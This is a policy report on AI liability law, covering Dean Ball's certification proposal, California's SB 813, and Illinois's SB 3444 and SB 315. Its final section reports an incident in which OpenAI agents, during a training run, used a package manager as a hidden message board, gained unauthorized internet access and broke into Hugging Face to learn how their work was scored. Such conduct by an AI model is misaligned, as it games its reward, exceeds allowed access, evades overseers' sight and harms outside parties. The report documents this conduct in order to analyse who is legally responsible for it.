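Under the state cybersecurity laws, nobody has to check whether a company followed its framework until a breach leads to a lawsuit. In 2025, California's legislature considered a compliance shield for AI that would have had private certifiers check beforehand. The bill, SB 813, became law in September 2026 without the shield.

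### Dean Ball's proposal

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) made the fullest case for a shield of this kind. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, though he wrote that the views were his own.

In his plan, a legislature creates a commission that licenses private certifiers. Each certifier publishes safety and security standards and audits its clients once a year. Developers choose whether to join. Those that join and pass cannot be sued in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

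Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die. The developer had skipped a test that a careful developer would have run. Under Ball's plan, the patients' families could sue the criminal, who probably has no money, but not the developer unless its conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Much would depend on how courts read those words. The plan does not protect a developer from claims over its own use of a model, so the company whose worm escaped during a test, in the example at the start of this report, would still be liable. Ball thinks few people would object to that.

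He prefers private certifiers to a government regulator partly because governments are slow. Agencies adopt new technology late, and Congress often gives them too little money even when both parties support their work. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which uses outdated computer systems to enforce export controls on AI chips. He also expects lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies to lobby a single AI regulator for rules that protect their jobs. Competing certifiers could revise their standards faster, and some could specialize, for example in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

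He objects that lawsuits would leave judges and juries with no technical expertise to write the first AI safety standards, in whatever order accidents reached them. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and about half of the money goes to lawyers and other costs. He fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back in their competition with China.

Ball also compares AI to the telephone. If a swindler defrauds thousands of people by phone, the victims cannot sue the phone company. Intelligence is involved in everything people do, so he suspects that a court would find that the developer of a highly intelligent system should have foreseen any misuse of it.

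Ball's comparison with phone companies has a weak point. His own paper lists monitoring for illicit requests and making models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, among the tasks for which only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility. Phone companies have no comparable way to stop fraud as it happens. A developer also isn't negligent merely because a harm was foreseeable. Ball's argument about open-weight models is better. He expects negligence to work like strict liability for anyone who publishes one, because the developer could always have been safer by keeping the model closed. A court could still find that publishing a particular model was reasonable, and Ball thinks the benefits of today's open models probably outweigh the added risks.

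The cost of litigation is also a weaker argument for Ball's plan than it seems. He contrasts the tort system with the federal vaccine injury program, which by one estimate delivers 85 percent of its money to victims. But that program pays people who can no longer easily sue, and Ball's plan has no such fund, so the families in the hospital example would get nothing from the developer or from anyone else able to pay.

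Ball offers lawmakers a weaker version of the shield for catastrophes. The full shield could apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above it, the developer would have either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. One practical difficulty, he notes, is that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit had measured it.

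This version fits his reasons better than the full shield does. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could face a constant stream of suits over small frauds, as a phone company would if the victims of its customers' frauds could sue it. Catastrophes would produce very few suits, although each would be enormous and hard to predict.

### SB 813 in 2025

SB 813 began on February 21, 2025, as a bill to make occupational therapists keep patient records for ten years instead of seven. On March 26 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced that text with a certification system for AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces every version of the bill.

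According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state attorney general would designate private certifiers, which the bill called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. An applicant for designation would have to submit a plan for auditing developers and for reducing severe risks, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that escape their developers' control. The plan would also have to specify how developers would report risks and incidents, and how much a model could change before it needed a new certificate.

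Once designated, a certifier would verify that developers took "heightened care", withdraw certificates from models that fell short, and report to the attorney general and the legislature every year. A designation would last three years, but the attorney general could revoke it if, for example, the certifier systematically ignored its own plan, lost its independence from the industry, or certified a model that went on to cause significant harm.

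In return, certification was an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury and property damage. The defendant had to prove only that the model was certified at the time of the injury. The defense failed only if the misconduct was intentional.

This shield was much broader than Ball's plan. It was not limited to misuse, so it would have covered the escaped worm if the company had already had the model certified. It had no exception for recklessness or gross negligence, and the committee read it as protecting companies and individuals who used a certified model as well as the model's developer. It also had no upper threshold of harm, so it applied to a disaster that killed thousands of people in the same way as to a broken arm.

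Even if the attorney general had revoked a certifier's designation because a model it certified had caused a disaster, the victims would have had no claim, because the model was certified when they were hurt. Ball does not specify whether revocation would be retroactive under his plan.

### The Senate committee's objections

The California Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill on April 29, 2025. It liked the idea of independent experts checking developers, and suggested that the trust a certificate would earn from customers and government buyers might be enough reward for getting certified. It objected mostly to the liability shield.

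The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars onto public roads anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer. Companies would also have a reason not to look for problems in certified systems, since what they found might later help to prove intent.

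The committee believed developers would do what certification required and no more. It contrasted the bill with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have set a minimum that the most powerful models had to meet, with negligence law still applying above it, whereas SB 813 would have turned the certifier's requirements into a maximum. Shavell's formulas predict the same effect.

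Other objections were that the attorney general had to judge highly technical plans but could not modify them, and that a certifier's independence depended on an annual self-audit. Opponents from a coalition of technology and children's advocacy groups added that the bill seemed to require at least one designation even if no applicant was good enough. In their example, if an armed AI drone accidentally brought down a passenger plane, nobody could sue the developer unless it had meant to bring the plane down.

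Fathom and 21 individuals supported the bill. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could hold developers to "state-of-the-art requirements". Trial lawyers opposed the bill, arguing that courts already let a company show that it followed good standards, and that victims should not lose their rights when the standards turn out to be bad.

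More surprisingly, the industry the bill would have protected also opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet objected to undefined terms such as "significant harm", the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies, and the creation of a new system when ISO and similar organizations already write standards. Their opposition is some evidence against the claim that developers join a certification system because of the shield. However, trade groups do not speak for every frontier developer, and these two may have hoped for a shield on easier terms.

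### How the shield disappeared

McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified model's developer had taken due care. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records that the committee then approved the bill 10 to 0.

The presumption was weak because a plaintiff could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The families in the hospital example could probably have done this with one credible expert who testified that a careful developer would have run the missing test. The case would then have continued as an ordinary negligence suit. The presumption would have helped the developer only against plaintiffs who had no evidence of carelessness, and they would usually lose anyway.

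Descriptions of SB 813 that mention a presumption of reasonable care refer to this 2025 version. The January 5, 2026 text had no liability clause. It had a new state commission approve certifiers, now called independent verification organizations, and barred commission members from owning shares in AI companies except through funds. The Senate passed that version 31 to 7 on January 27, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026).

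The Assembly rewrote the bill again. Its first draft proposed a different commission, with two of its seven seats reserved for businesses that develop or use AI, which would write two levels of safety standards. A later draft added a sentence about how audits count in court. The final amendments dropped the commission and its standards, and gave a shorter list of tasks to the state's Government Operations Agency.

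| Version | Who approves certifiers | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Affirmative defense, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney general | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | New state commission | None |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is evidence |

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and the secretary of state filed it that day as Chapter 179. The enacted text on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 813* (2026), is headed "Approved by Governor September 09, 2026". CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that he signed the bill on a Wednesday, and September 9 was a Wednesday. GovBuddy's summary gives August 26 as the date of the final step, which cannot be right because the Senate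 did not agree to the Assembly's changes until August 30. The summary also describes a commission that the final law does not contain.

### What an audit is worth in court now

One liability provision remains. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit "has been performed" under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law also provides that failing to comply with such a standard does not by itself make anyone liable.

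Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a note for businesses, calls the clause's exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The most natural reading is more modest, and treats AI audits roughly as the Restatement treats compliance with a safety regulation. The clause probably stops a California judge from excluding an audit as irrelevant, the way Pennsylvania courts exclude compliance evidence in strict liability cases. It gives the developer no presumption or liability cap, and it leaves the victims' claim intact.

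The clause can also help victims, because it refers to audits with bad results as well as good ones. If the auditor in the hospital example had warned that a test was missing, the families would want the jury to read the report. Mondaq advises investors to look for unresolved deficiencies in a company's audits when assessing its exposure to lawsuits. A developer that expects a bad result therefore has some reason not to commission an audit, and the law does not require one.

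An audit's scope may limit its value to either side. An earlier draft defined an audit as an assessment of whether a system met the minimum safety and security requirements of state law. The enacted definition covers the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that a developer has and follows a procedure for testing whether its model helps people make pathogens, without judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Another draft required verification organizations to be able to make that judgment, but the enacted version omits this requirement.

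It is also unclear which standards count. Earlier drafts required the commission to write and publish them. The enacted law only requires the agency to "identify and consider" existing standards when deciding who qualifies as a verification organization, and these can include standards written by companies that develop AI. A developer could argue that an audit against its own industry's standard counts, and a judge would then have to decide whether the agency had identified that standard or only looked at it.

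The clause has little to apply to for now, because the agency has not yet published its criteria. The law set a deadline of January 1, 2028, but Newsom moved it to May 1, 2027 in an executive order issued on September 18, 2026. A companion law, AB 1405, requires everyone who conducts these audits in California to register with the state from January 1, 2029. Mondaq gives two dates for when the register opens, May 1 and December 1, 2027.

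The same order may give verification organizations a larger role than the law does. By November 16, 2026, the agency must advise the governor on whether to place these organizations in frontier developers' offices and whether they should verify the safety frameworks that developers publish under SB 53. The agency must also consider a government-verified "kill switch" for shutting down frontier models.

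### Certifiers whose clients pay them

Every version of SB 813 allowed developers to pay the organizations that assess them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee saw this as a conflict of interest and predicted a race to the bottom, in which certifiers lower their standards to attract clients.

This danger would be serious because the market for certifying frontier developers would be small. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify as certifiers, and counted itself among them. If three certifiers shared six frontier developers, each would have two clients on average, and a certifier that refused one of them a certificate might lose half its income from frontier developers. Catastrophes are also too rare to show outsiders that standards had slipped.

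Ball expected this objection. Under his plan, the commission can revoke the license of a certifier that behaves negligently, for instance by ignoring a client's violations, and every client then loses its protection. If Companies A and B share a careless certifier and Company B causes a disaster, Company A loses its protection too, so both companies have a reason to avoid a certifier known for leniency.

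The strength of that reason depends on what triggers the revocation. Suppose Company A has $20 billion in assets and a shield that saves it $20 million a year in expected damages. Testing would cost it $5 million a year less with a lenient certifier than with a strict one, and losing the shield for three years would cost it $60 million. If the commission acted only after a disaster at Company B, which had a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected cost to Company A would be $60,000 a year, and it would choose the lenient certifier. If the commission instead inspected certifiers and had a one in five chance each year of catching a lenient one, the expected cost would be $12 million a year, and Company A would choose the strict one.

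Ball does provide for regular audits of the certifiers, so his plan could work if the commission did them well. But the commission would need enough money and expertise to recognize a bad safety audit, and Ball proposes private certifiers because governments often lack both. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a certifier's license. With only three certifiers, revoking one license could strip a third of the industry of its protection, including developers that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument that suits only serious misconduct.

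He also replies that firms capture government regulators too, since regulators often depend on the industry for information, and that certifiers could compete on price and better testing tools, some built with AI, and not only on leniency. To keep certifiers independent, he suggests making their staff sell shares in AI companies, limiting how many staff come from the industry, and keeping people who recently worked there off their boards. He adds that a reputation for safety would matter to developers that sell to banks and hospitals. These points are reasonable, but only reputation gives a developer a motive to prefer a stricter certifier, and only if customers can tell a strict certificate from a lenient one.

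California's enacted law takes a middle position by letting a verification organization accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. A late draft had excluded organizations with financial, operational or management dependence on the party they assessed. The final amendments removed "financial" from that test and kept the other two. According to Mondaq, AB 1405 also bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from assigning anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

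These rules prevent the crudest arrangement, in which a company pays for a passing result. A company can still switch auditors the year after a harsh report. A legislature could address that by having the state choose the auditor and pay it from a fund to which all developers contribute, but California did not. Outsiders will also find it hard to detect leniency. The January 2026 version of the bill would have required each auditing organization to report its overall results and the remedies it had prescribed, whereas the enacted law requires only an annual report on methods, governance and funding.

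Removing the shield probably did more to reduce the conflict than any of these rules. Under a shield, a certificate from a lenient certifier protects a developer just as well as one from a strict certifier, so the developer has little reason to pay for strictness. When an audit is only evidence, the victims' lawyers can tell the jury if the auditor has never found a serious problem at any company, so a careful auditor's report helps the developer more. But this effect will be weak for frontier developers because few cases are likely to reach a jury.

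### Whether certification could demand more than negligence law

Supporters of certification claim it would make developers safer than negligence law does. Ball's certifiers are supposed to enforce a higher standard of care and would check compliance every year, whereas a court examines a developer's care only after someone has been hurt.

This can happen when a developer could not pay for a disaster. The developer in the earlier example has $20 billion in assets and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm. For simplicity, assume it would be liable whenever the disaster occurred. A measure that halves the risk costs $15 million a year but saves the developer only $10 million in expected damages, so liability alone doesn't give it enough reason to adopt the measure. If a certifier requires the measure in exchange for a full shield worth $20 million, the developer comes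 out $5 million ahead. Society prevents $50 million of expected harm at a cost of $15 million, a net gain even though the victims lose their claims.

The gain is limited because certification is voluntary. Leaving reputation and legal fees aside, a developer will not seek certification if meeting its requirements costs more than the shield is worth. If the measure cost $30 million, the developer would decline, even though the measure would still be worthwhile for society. Weakening the shield reduces how much a certifier can require developers to spend, and Ball accepts that some companies might not take part if they got only a presumption.

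The gain also depends on the certifier requiring the measure. If a rival certifier asks only for $1 million of paperwork, the developer will get the same shield there, then drop any precautions it had been taking to avoid lawsuits. A shield can therefore produce more or less safety than negligence law, depending on whether the certifier knows what to require and insists on it.

The Institute for Law and AI has warned against granting safe harbors while AI's risks and the remedies for them are still poorly understood. The Senate committee similarly said that no certification process could anticipate every risk of a complex system. In the example above, a certifier that did not know about the $15 million measure could not require it.

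Ball agrees that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. He draws the opposite conclusion because judges and juries would have to set standards with the same gaps in knowledge and less expertise than a certifier. Waiting also has a drawback, since developers are releasing more capable models in the meantime.

Under a liability shield, though, a certifier's ignorance can do more harm than a jury's. A jury's mistake about reasonable care decides one case, and later juries can hear better evidence, whereas a certifier's mistake would block the claims of everyone injured by its clients' models until somebody noticed. This is a reason to let certifiers develop standards now, as Ball wants, and to decide later whether compliance should defeat a claim. California's law roughly follows this order, although its drafters may have lacked the votes for anything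 else.

The main risk of this sequence is that developers will ignore a voluntary system that offers them so little protection in court. Nobody can tell how large the reward must be to attract developers until verification organizations qualify and developers decide whether to hire them. Even then the answer may be unclear, because if a governor put verification organizations inside developers' offices, few developers would be taking part voluntarily.

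## Illinois SB 3444, a shield for catastrophic harm alone

Illinois's SB 3444 would have removed AI developers' liability for negligence in the largest disasters while leaving existing law in place for ordinary harms. Dean Ball's plan, by contrast, let legislatures give developers less protection against catastrophic claims than against ordinary ones. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on February 4, 2026, and OpenAI testified in favor of it. The Senate never voted on it. In July, Illinois enacted a different law, SB 315, which does not protect developers from lawsuits.

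### Which developers and harms the bill covered

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) defines a developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A model qualifies if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations or if its computing cost exceeded $100 million. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, cites a Wired report that the definition would probably cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The bill sets no minimum revenue, so it would also cover a startup that had spent most of its money on one large model and could pay victims very little.

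The shield covers only "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, lists weapons development as a critical harm in itself, but under the bill it counts only if it leads to deaths, injuries or damage on that scale.

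If a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen that kills 5,000 people, the shield applies. It also applies if a model acting on its own breaks into hospital networks and 150 patients die. But if a hacker directs the model through the same attack step by step, the harm falls outside the definition, and the patients' families can sue the developer for negligence. The developer's liability would therefore depend on how closely the hacker supervised the model, and the developer would have more protection if nobody supervised it.

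The crime does not have to be intentional. A model running a dam could open the wrong gates and drown 120 people, and a human operator who did the same might be guilty of a crime of recklessness or negligence. A court would have to decide what a person in the model's place would have been thinking.

The bill also lacks two limits found in similar legislation. California's SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, but SB 3444 has no such requirement. If a model acting alone defrauded 10,000 people of $150,000 each over a year, the developer could argue that the $1.5 billion total was a critical harm and defeat all 10,000 claims. Illinois's other two frontier AI bills don't count a fall in share value as property damage. SB 3444 has no such exclusion, so a developer could try to reach the $1 billion threshold by counting what investors lost after an accident.

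### What happens at the threshold

Suppose a careless developer's model seriously injures 99 people in a way the bill covers, and a jury awards each of them $10 million. The developer owes $990 million, but it would owe nothing if the model had seriously injured one more person.

This would reverse the usual positions in court, with the developer trying to prove that more people were seriously injured and the victims trying to prove that fewer were. The bill does not define "serious injury" or specify when a court should count the victims. Sixty people could sue in the month after an accident and lose their claims a year later if a hundredth victim fell ill.

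In the same session, Illinois legislators were considering H.B. 5044. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported the bill, it would let courts hold chatbot providers strictly liable for the harm their chatbots cause. If both bills had passed, a chatbot company could have owed damages to one injured user no matter how careful it had been, while a careless developer whose model helped kill 5,000 people could have owed nothing.

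The threshold would also change which risks a developer has a financial reason to reduce. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets can remove either a 1 percent yearly chance of a $900 million accident or a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster that the bill covers. If it always had to pay for the harm it caused, preventing the accident would save it an average of $9 million a year and preventing the disaster $20 million (0.1 percent of its assets), so it would start with the disaster. Under SB 3444, preventing the disaster would save it nothing in damages unless it was reckless, even though society would gain $100 million a year on average, compared with $9 million from preventing the accident.

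There is still a reasonable argument for capping liability for the largest disasters, since no developer could pay for them and the fear of an enormous verdict can make a solvent firm overcautious. But unlike SB 3444, the Price-Anderson Act combines its limit on nuclear liability with billions of dollars for victims, and a federal agency licenses every reactor. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Politico, in remarks quoted by PPC Land, that scientists know fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents, and that having the government cover extreme AI risks without comparable regulation would be like "giving up on policy" for reducing them.

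SB 3444 also does little to provide the predictability Ball wanted, because it shields developers only from the rare suits that could bankrupt them, not from the many small suits over users' misconduct.

### The conditions for protection

A developer loses the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. A developer that skipped a test any careful developer would have run is negligent, but probably not reckless if it never realized the danger.

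*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, who called this a very low bar and said that for highly dangerous activities, the defendant's state of mind typically does not matter. She was describing strict liability, which American courts have not yet applied to frontier AI. The bill would replace negligence, not strict liability, with recklessness. That is still a large loss for victims, because most accidents come from carelessness.

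The developer must also have published a safety and security protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at the time of release. The duty to follow the protocol ends at release. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor the model afterward, but the developer could stop monitoring the day after release and keep its protection, unless stopping was itself reckless.

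The company in the opening example would probably have no shield, because the conditions are written for models that have been released. Its worm escaped during a test, before the company had published a transparency report for the model.

A developer can skip both documents if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. This spares developers from writing a new report for every small update. The comparison must be with a model the developer has evaluated, so models could not drift far through a series of untested versions. But new abilities can surprise developers, and this rule would help a developer that had not foreseen them.

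### Other ways to qualify

A developer that has written a similar protocol can also qualify for the shield by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for the code of practice. The shield does not depend on whether the developer then follows the code.

Another option is an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement must give the agency access to the developer's models for research and evaluation, facilitate tests of dangers such as cyber and biological risks, and leave the government free to release information about its evaluations of public models. The agency does not have to approve anything. If its tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, the developer would still have a qualifying agreement, although releasing the model after that result might be reckless.

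Some developers may already have met much of what this option requires. In May 2026, the AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had announced that Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft were signing agreements for testing before release. Those agreements may not include every term the bill lists.

The bill provides that a developer using either option is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)". That subsection contains both the recklessness condition and the publishing conditions, so a developer could argue that signing an agreement excused even recklessness. A court would probably reject this argument, because signing a contract in advance is not a way to comply with a rule about the cause of an accident.

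Finally, a developer satisfies the bill if it complies with another state's "substantially similar" framework. Developers already have to follow SB 53 in California, so they could probably have gained the Illinois shield without changing anything. Rewarding them for doing what the law already requires would add little safety, as with the Ohio hospitals that already follow federal data rules.

The shield would have covered only claims governed by Illinois law. An epidemic would hurt people in every state, and courts often apply the law of the place where the injury happened. People hurt in Illinois would have lost their negligence claims, while people hurt in Indiana might have kept theirs. The whole Act would also have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, and the bill does not specify what would have happened to claims over earlier disasters.

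### Why a self-written plan is a weak condition

Under SB 3444, the developer writes its own protocol, whereas a company in Ohio that wants the cybersecurity defense has to match a framework that somebody else wrote. The protocol must give a "high-level summary" of each topic the bill lists, including tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. It must explain "whether and how" the developer will use outside assessors, so a developer could write that it will not use any. For each threshold, it must give an "illustrative summary" of what the developer may do when a model reaches that threshold. The bill does not set the thresholds or forbid the release of a model that exceeds them.

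Because the shield depends on following the protocol, it also rewards vague promises. Suppose Company A promises not to release a model that lets more than 10 percent of untrained volunteers complete a dangerous laboratory step, and Company B promises to "consider test results along with other relevant factors". Each company tests its model, finds that 12 percent of volunteers succeed, and releases it. Company A loses the shield because it broke its promise, while Company B is protected because it kept its own, although its model is equally dangerous. Company A could also have kept the shield by raising its limit to 15 percent the week before release, because the bill has no rules about revising a protocol.

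Outsiders would have trouble checking whether a developer had followed even a precise protocol. The bill requires no audit, and the developer can redact trade secrets and other proprietary information from both documents. To find a breach, victims would have to sue and obtain the developer's internal records before the court dismissed the case.

Supporters of self-written plans can point out that no outside body has yet published a measurable safety standard for frontier models, that a developer may know more than a standards committee, and that publishing the plans lets researchers and journalists compare companies. These are good reasons to make developers publish their plans, as SB 53 does, but much weaker reasons to cancel a victim's claim, because a court without an outside standard to rely on has more need to ask whether the developer was careful.

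Being able to sue over recklessness would give victims some protection against the worst plans. If Company B's transparency report disclosed the 12 percent result, the victims' lawyers could use it to show that the company knew about the danger. But this gives developers a reason to disclose little in their reports, and the bill requires only a summary of the results.

### What the companies and critics argued in April

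Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team testified for the bill. According to Tolomia, she argued for a federal framework and against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice told Wired that the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

The patchwork argument is fair when applied to duties, because a developer that must file different reports on different schedules in 50 states wastes effort it could spend on safety. It is less persuasive about liability. Negligence law already varies between states for cars, drugs and software, and the bill would have added to that variation by giving Illinois a rule that other states lacked.

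Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency laws should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The phrase overstates the protection in the bill, which kept liability for intentional and reckless conduct and for all smaller harms.

Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. That bill would have required large developers to publish and follow a safety plan that, if carried out, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk. It also would have banned the use or release of any model that posed such a risk. An outside auditor would have checked each developer every year and reported any passages in the plan that were too unclear to judge compliance, such as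 Company B's promise. The bill provided only for civil penalties sought by the attorney general and gave injured children no new claim, although Munis writes that developers would be "held liable" under it if their models harmed children.

Weil told Munis that SB 3444 offered nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. According to Transformer, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". PPC Land reports that his alternative was to require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are.

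Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, cited a poll in which 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll shows that a general exemption would be unpopular. It is weaker evidence about SB 3444 because the question, as he described it, included no conditions, and his organization was backing the rival bill.

By April 14, Cunningham had backed away from his bill's main provision. He wrote to Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, and that Illinois would hold the AI industry responsible for negligence as it does other corporations.

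### OpenAI's statement in May

In May, Niedermeyer sent the Illinois Senate written testimony that Transformer published in part. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," she wrote. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and a path toward national standards. She added that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor and that some people had taken this as support.

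The bill's text makes this explanation hard to accept in full. SB 3444 does not require developers to publish anything. The protocol, the transparency report, the EU option and the federal agreement are all ways to earn the shield, so without the shield the bill would contain almost nothing for a supporter to endorse. Transformer also reports that the sponsor had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". But OpenAI may have expected the legislature to turn the conditions into duties. In April it had told Politico that it wanted a consistent framework in Illinois with penalties similar to those in California and New York.

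During the same testimony period, OpenAI joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, a reworked version of SB 3261. Transformer noted that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had supported mandatory outside audits in a state bill. SB 3444 stalled. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and returned it to the Assignments Committee on May 22.

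### What SB 315 requires

SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (Governing, 2026). Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that several technology trade groups opposed the bill, including one backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, describes its annual independent audits as the first that any state has required.

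| Bill | Developer's main duty | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | Effect on victims' lawsuits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | None; publishing documents earns the shield | None | None stated | Ends negligence claims over critical harms | No vote |
| SB 3261 | Publish and follow a plan; release no model that poses unreasonable catastrophic risk | Every year | $1 million per violation | No provision | Reworked as SB 315 |
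| SB 315 | Publish and follow a framework | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Existing claims remain; no new claim | Signed July 6, 2026 |

The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, imposes its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

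The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough, and the law omits SB 3261's ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk. Company B could therefore pass an Illinois audit with its vague promise. However, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and can recommend improvements if it finds material deviations.

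Unlike SB 3444, this law would not protect Company B from its victims' lawsuits, even if the company passed. The law's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". People hurt by the company's model could still sue for negligence and argue that a careful developer would have promised more. A developer can also satisfy the Illinois law by meeting an equivalent federal rule, which must itself require independent audits, but doing so counts only as compliance with the Illinois law.

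The law does not create a new claim either. Lawmakers added a clause saying so in a late round of amendments, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the California and New York laws work the same way. Someone injured by a model would have to prove that its developer was careless and that this caused the injury, and showing that the developer had missed an audit would not be enough.

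Preserving those lawsuits matters because the penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer's framework promises the safety measure from the earlier example, which costs $6 million a year and halves a 0.1 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster. Dropping the measure would risk a penalty of $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, so the penalty alone would not justify keeping it unless the attorney general counted several violations. But if the developer has $20 billion in assets and can be sued, the measure also saves it up to $10 million a year in expected damages, which is enough to justify the expense.

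The audits could make the claims in such lawsuits easier to prove. Developers can avoid a damaging report in California by not commissioning an audit, but not in Illinois. State agencies may not release their unredacted copies under the public-records law, but the developer must keep its own unredacted copy while the model is in use and for five years afterward. Victims' lawyers would know the report existed and could ask a court to order the developer to produce it. A favorable report could help the developer as evidence that it kept its promises, though the jury would decide how much weight to give those promises.

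## Proposals under which compliance is no defense, and the federal debate of 2026

Illinois's SB 315 preserved victims' existing rights to sue but created no new ones. Other proposals from 2026 would make it easier to sue AI developers, and under some of them a developer that had met every recognized standard could still owe damages. Much of the federal debate about these proposals followed an incident in July.

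### The Hugging Face intrusion

According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and datasets. An agent is a program that uses a model to choose and carry out steps toward a goal.

In Keith's *Panel* (2026), Soham Mehta, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, said that OpenAI's agents used a package manager, a tool for installing software, as a message board during a training run. He said they then gained unauthorized internet access and attacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was scoring their work. He also said Hugging Face repelled the attack, but Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents compromised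 parts of Hugging Face's systems.

The intrusion did far less damage than the worm in the opening example, which also escaped during a test. As of early November, no incident disclosed by the leading labs had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Current law gives the victim of such an attack several possible claims, each with a weakness. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but only if the access was intentional, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. In a negligence case, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI was careless in isolating or monitoring its agents, and a court might dismiss the claim if the loss was purely economic. Product liability usually applies to products a company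 sells or distributes, and OpenAI traced the attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally.

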